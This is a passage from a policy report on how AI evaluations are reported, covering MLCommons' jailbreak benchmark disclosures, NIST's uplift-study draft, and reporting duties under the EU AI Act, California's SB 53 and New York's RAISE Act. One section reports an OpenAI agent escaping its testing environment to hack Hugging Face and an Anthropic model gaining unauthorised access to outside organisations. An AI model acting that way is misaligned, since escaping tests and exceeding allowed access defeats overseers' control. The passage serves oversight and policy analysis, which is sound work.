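NVR is the share of responses that do not violate the safety standard. On average, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap was much larger for the three smaller models, averaging about 21 points. If every model had equal weight, this implies that the gap for the five larger models averaged close to zero.

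| Information | Public | Authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each model | Overall grade and resilience gap | Results by type of harm or attack |
| Results across all models | Results by type of harm and by type of attack | The individual responses and scores |
| Attacks | Broad categories | Specific methods, prompts and code |
| Automated grader | Scoring rules, stages and error rates | Component models, prompts and thresholds |

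MLCommons assessed each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause, because nobody can take back a published result. It considered how severe and reversible the harm would be, and whether a lack of information was what held attackers back. For weapons capable of mass harm, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than combined results for all models. But child-safety experts advised that results for individual models on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it, and MLCommons expects to release these in future.

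A member organisation suggested that MLCommons publish such sensitive results only with margins of error. MLCommons adopted this condition but could not yet meet it, so it withheld every model's results by type of harm. The decision is reasonable on statistical grounds. If a model gave unsafe responses to 2 of the 24 plain requests in a category, the 95% interval for its rate of unsafe responses would run from about 2% to 26%, even with perfect grading. The grader also had an error rate above target and tended to classify safe responses as unsafe.

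However, the same grader produced the overall results that MLCommons did publish. Using more requests reduces the effect of chance on those results but does not correct for a grader that is too strict. The condition also protects companies from embarrassing comparisons, and the contributors include employees of NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. It therefore helps that MLCommons disclosed where the idea came from, although it did not name the member.

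Secrecy makes one of the main findings harder to interpret. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to plain requests. They may have been robust, failed to understand the altered requests, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Grading errors could also explain the result. Outsiders would need the prompts and responses to tell these explanations apart. MLCommons reserves this evidence for authorised auditors and researchers, but the only outside check that Maple and colleagues mention is a member organisation's review of the attack code.

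MLCommons gave developers 14 days' notice before publication. Under its policy, a developer of an open-weight model can prevent publication only if the licence or terms of use prohibit benchmarking, and none of the eight did. Such prohibitions could become a bigger obstacle when MLCommons adds closed models, whose terms may include them. A report that names the companies that refused would then be more informative than one that simply leaves their models out.

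### The draft on uplift studies

On 24 November 2026, NIST released a separate draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI in general. NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027, so the draft's recommendations on reporting could still change. Like AI 800-2, it is a draft of practices and creates no legal duty to report.

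An uplift study needs to disclose details that a benchmark report does not. Its result depends on the participants' expertise and training, how long they had, and what the comparison group could use. A model may seem very helpful if the comparison group had no internet access, but much less helpful if that group had a good search engine. The tested model's version and safeguards also matter, as they do in a STREAM report.

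*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses uplift studies as randomised controlled trials, the design that medicine's CONSORT checklist covers. Several of the checklist's items would apply directly to uplift studies, including the one on the precision of the estimated effect.

Precision is especially important when a developer reports that it found no significant uplift. Suppose 4 of 20 people complete a task without the model and 6 of 20 complete it with the model. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its approximate 95% interval runs from −17 to +37, which includes both no benefit and a very large one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 30%, a study would need about 290 people in each group. A report that gives only "no significant uplift" could make a small, inconclusive study look like evidence of safety.

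## Legal duties to report evaluations in the European Union, California and New York

The European Union and California already require leading AI developers to report some of their evaluations, and New York will from 1 January 2027. NIST's guidance, by contrast, is voluntary. The laws concern severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, so a developer does not have to explain its score on a mathematics test unless the score is relevant to such a risk.

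| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | AI Act and its Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
| Who must report evaluations | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ training operations and annual revenue over $500 million | Same as California |
| Main recipient | The EU's AI Office | The public | The public |
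| Deadline | When the model goes on the market | When the developer deploys a new or substantially modified model | Same as California |
| Permitted redactions | Only those that national security law requires, in the AI Office's copy | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal compliance | Same as California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
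| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### What the EU's AI Office receives

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. The Act has little detail on how to report the results. Most of that detail is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, or comply in some other way.

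In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had expected the duties to cover only 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years and recommended that the Commission update the threshold.

Signatories must send the AI Office a "Safety and Security Model Report" for each model. The public gets at most a summary of this report, which is separate from the model report or system card that companies usually publish.

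| Subject | What the AI Office receives | What the public summary must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Results | All evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with comparisons to human baselines where applicable | A high-level description of the risk assessment's results |
| Method | The tasks, scoring and elicitation, and how scores differ between model versions and settings | Nothing specific |
| Examples | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | Nothing specific |
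| Evaluators | The access and resources that internal and outside evaluators had, why the company chose the outsiders, and any available reports by them | Nothing specific |
| Decision to release | Why the risks are acceptable, with what safety margin, and what would undermine that conclusion | Nothing specific |
| Safeguards | Each safety measure and its limitations | A high-level description |

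The AI Office's version covers much of what STREAM and the audit card call for, including evaluators' access, which Staufer and colleagues found most governance frameworks neglected. Companies must also send all relevant results, which makes it harder to report only the most reassuring test, although they decide which results are relevant.

Five random samples are enough to show what a test looks like and whether the scoring seems sensible, but not to find rare failures. If 1% of a model's answers were dangerous, five samples would include a dangerous one only about 5% of the time. The AI Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The Code lets the Office request more samples, so its staff have to know when to ask for them.

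Companies can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office believes they are acting in good faith, but they must send an interim report in the meantime. It must explain why they consider the risks acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape. It does not have to include the evaluation results, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before officials see them. After that, companies update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed.

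The duty to publish a summary is much weaker. Companies must publish one only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they need not publish one for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer compared with an earlier model. They may also remove commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. A company could therefore comply fully with the Code and publish almost nothing about its tests.

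The Code gives some outside evaluators more freedom to publish. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and may not normally delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. OpenAI's 2025 contract extracts let the company refuse publication entirely. But the 30-business-day limit is in the Code's rules on monitoring after release, so it may not help an evaluator hired to test an unreleased model.

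### EU enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

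The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler represents AI providers and had found the office very cooperative before August. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn about tests that a company left out of its report.

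In October, the Commission disclosed that it had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), drawing on reporting by Euronews, says the AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen listed "external evaluation" among the subjects of the requests.

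Constantin reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that the Code requires a Model Report when a company places a model on the market, but a model can cause harm while the company is still testing it.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the steps reported so far are mainly requests for information, and the AI Office has few people to read the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code's drafting chairs had called for 100 in the AI safety unit alone.

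### California's transparency report

In California, by contrast, developers disclose to the public on their websites rather than directly to a regulator, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every developer of a model above the computing threshold to publish a transparency report with basic facts unrelated to evaluations, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

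Developers with revenue over $500 million must add summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk under their own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- other steps they took to follow the framework

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Tests for discrimination, for instance, do not measure catastrophic risk under this definition.

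"Summaries" could contain very little detail. A developer might write, "We assessed whether the model could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It remained below our thresholds. Two outside organisations took part in the tests." This invented summary would address the first three points, but readers would not learn the scores, the number of questions, whether safeguards were on or what the outside organisations did. The law encourages developers to follow the industry's best practice but does not require it.

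Developers can put the information in an ordinary system card, so companies that already publish detailed cards may have little to add. If they redact anything, they must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as security and secrecy allow, and must keep the full text for five years. Unlike STREAM, the law does not require them to show that text to an independent party.

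California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. They could alert officials to a capable system before the public knows about it, but the office does not receive the evaluation itself.

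The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only large developers are liable for it. Smaller developers have to publish the basic transparency report, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

### New York's version

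New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The governor objected that the bill would place broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law close to California's.

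The text of the amended Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's list of summaries almost word for word. One report can therefore probably satisfy both states. The main differences are in administration:

- A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system, and large developers will pay for it.
- The office must agree to any alternative to the three-month schedule for reporting on internal use, whereas in California the developer can specify one.
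- Large developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts every two years, and face a fine of $1,000 a day if they fail to file it or to correct false information.
- The office can make rules and may consider further reporting requirements.

New York officials' power to add reporting requirements without a new law could matter most for evaluations. They might, for example, require developers to report the number of questions and a confidence interval for each test. California's law gives its Office of Emergency Services no comparable power over transparency reports, although another state department will recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered.

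### The audits that both states dropped

Earlier versions of the California and New York laws would have required outside checks on what companies report. California's version included annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's bill originally required developers to hire auditors and report to the attorney general each year, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Neither requirement is in the final laws. The companies that have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December did so voluntarily.

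Without audits, officials may struggle to find violations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that, without a strong requirement for outside verification, California may enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases. Officials can easily spot a missing report, but they cannot tell from the statement "the model remained below our thresholds" whether the testers tried hard enough to exceed them. The main alternative to audits is whistleblowing, and SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they report violations.

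### Federal opposition to the state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the order as part of a growing conflict between the states and the federal government.

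The order did not repeal either law. California's took effect three weeks later, and New York completed its amendments the following March. The federal government would need a court ruling or an act of Congress to remove the duties. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law overrides it. Companies preparing for New York's start date face some risk that the rules will change, but they must publish under California's law in the meantime.

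### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under these rules

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a useful test of the rules because METR compared part of the public version with the private one. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of 2, but did not disclose how close to 2 the private estimate was.

SB 53 may not cover this estimate, because faster research is not one of the law's catastrophic risks, although it could contribute to a loss of control. If the estimate were part of a catastrophic risk assessment, "less than a factor of 2" would probably be enough for a summary, because the law does not require developers to report uncertainty. The rule against misleading statements would be hard to apply, since the public wording was literally true and the good-faith exception might protect it.

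A company that followed the EU Code would have to tell the AI Office more. Its Model Report would have to describe how the company uses the model to develop other models. If the estimate supported the company's decision to proceed, the company would also have to explain the safety margin and the conditions under which its reasoning would fail. Officials would need details like the private estimate and its uncertainty to judge that margin, but the public summary could still omit them.

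New York's law was not yet in force, and its wording would lead to much the same result as California's. Of the three regimes, only the EU's would clearly have given an official the more candid figure, and none would clearly have made it public.

### The case for a legal duty

The California and New York legislatures gave the same main reason for acting: leading developers had begun to publish safety information voluntarily, but not all did so consistently or in enough detail. A legal duty sets a minimum for all of them, including competitors who would otherwise gain by disclosing less.

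Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere use the Foundation Model Transparency Index to score AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose about topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how their models are used. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

The 18-point fall in the average score does not show that a typical company became that much less open, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The 2025 average is more useful on its own. It shows that, without a general legal duty to disclose, companies earned on average well under half of the available points. But the index covers much more than evaluations, and the two state laws would not affect many of its items.

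Penalties also have to be large enough to deter companies from breaking a reporting duty. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 3% of revenue, while a $1 million fine in California would be 0.002%. The threat of a lawsuit and bad publicity may influence such a company more than the fine. California could also seek a separate penalty for each violation, but a company that considered its test results embarrassing might still find it cheaper to withhold them.

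Disclosure laws may not be enough even if every company complies. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited" and questions whether a law based on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. A company could truthfully report a dangerous result and release the model anyway. SB 53 requires the company to follow a safety framework, but the company writes that framework itself.

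### Cost, trade secrets and unclear readers

Opponents of such laws argue that reporting takes skilled staff away from testing. The amount of work varies greatly by jurisdiction. In California, a large developer with a good system card may need to add only a few paragraphs. The EU's Model Report takes much more work because it requires samples from every relevant evaluation and regular updates, although the Code allows smaller companies to give less detail. Because the laws mostly cover companies that can afford to train the largest models, the workload is a stronger objection to extending the duties to smaller companies than to the duties themselves.

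Trade secrets are a harder problem because a detailed account of elicitation could show competitors how to get better performance from their own models. In the EU, officials receive the full report under confidentiality rules, and companies may remove sensitive material from the public summary. This protects the secrets, but outside scientists cannot check the officials' judgement. California and New York let companies decide what to redact, which protects the secrets from officials as well. An attestation of the kind STREAM recommends would be a compromise.

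A third objection is that companies may write reports for no particular reader. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026), Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that investors, governments, civil society groups and researchers make different decisions and need different information. They think benchmark results may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. They recommend standard topics, consistent methods and a regular schedule, as in financial reporting. The article states that both have ties to Partnership on AI, which has published its own disclosure recommendations.

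The objection applies more to California than to the EU. The AI Office reads reports for a specific task and can ask follow-up questions. California's transparency reports are for anyone who visits a company's website, and the law does not require a standard format that would let readers compare companies. These weaknesses are a reason to improve the reports rather than abolish them. A company could open with a page on what it tested, what it concluded and how certain it is, and then give specialists the scores and settings.

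### A proposal for companies that cite benchmarks

If companies use benchmark scores to show that they comply with a law, officials also need to know whether the benchmark still works. In May 2026, Esposito and Zhang proposed in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that such companies should have to disclose:

- how difficult the questions are, from the easiest to the hardest
- whether anyone has tested for contamination
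- the credentials and pay arrangements of the experts who wrote the hardest questions
- the date of the benchmark's last substantial update

Their argument starts from how much a single question helps to distinguish the best models:

$$d_j = \varphi(\theta_j - c)\,(1 - z_j)$$

Here θ_j is the difficulty of question j, c is the ability of the leading models, and z_j, between 0 and 1, is how far contamination or training for the test has compromised the question. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability, because we can't tell which model is better from a question that every model gets right or every model gets wrong.

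For example, two models might score 90 and 95 on a test of 100 questions. If both answer the 80 easiest questions correctly, the whole difference comes from the remaining 20, where one gets 10 right and the other gets 15. The 95% confidence intervals for those 20 questions are about 30–70% and 53–89%, so the test gives only weak evidence that the models differ. A regulator who saw only the total scores might think all 100 questions helped distinguish the models.

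Esposito and Zhang do not want companies to publish the questions. They argue that releasing questions that are still in use makes a benchmark less valid, while disclosing its procedures, experts and checks makes it more valid. Their mathematical model assumes both effects, so it does not prove them. It also leaves out the benefit of letting outsiders find mistakes, such as those in FrontierMath.

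The case for disclosing experts' credentials rests partly on pay data for more than 1,000 professionals on the recruitment platform micro1. Pay premiums were about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This suggests that people who can write difficult questions are scarce, but not that impressive qualifications make for a better benchmark. An error rate from an independent check of the answers would be more direct evidence of a benchmark's quality.

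Neither California's nor New York's law requires any of the four disclosures. In the EU, companies already have to describe their tests and scoring, and the AI Office could request the four disclosures as well. The date of the last update and the results of contamination checks would be the easiest to add, because companies can report them without revealing any test questions. Difficulty would take more work to report, because someone has to estimate it from the results of several models or groups of people.
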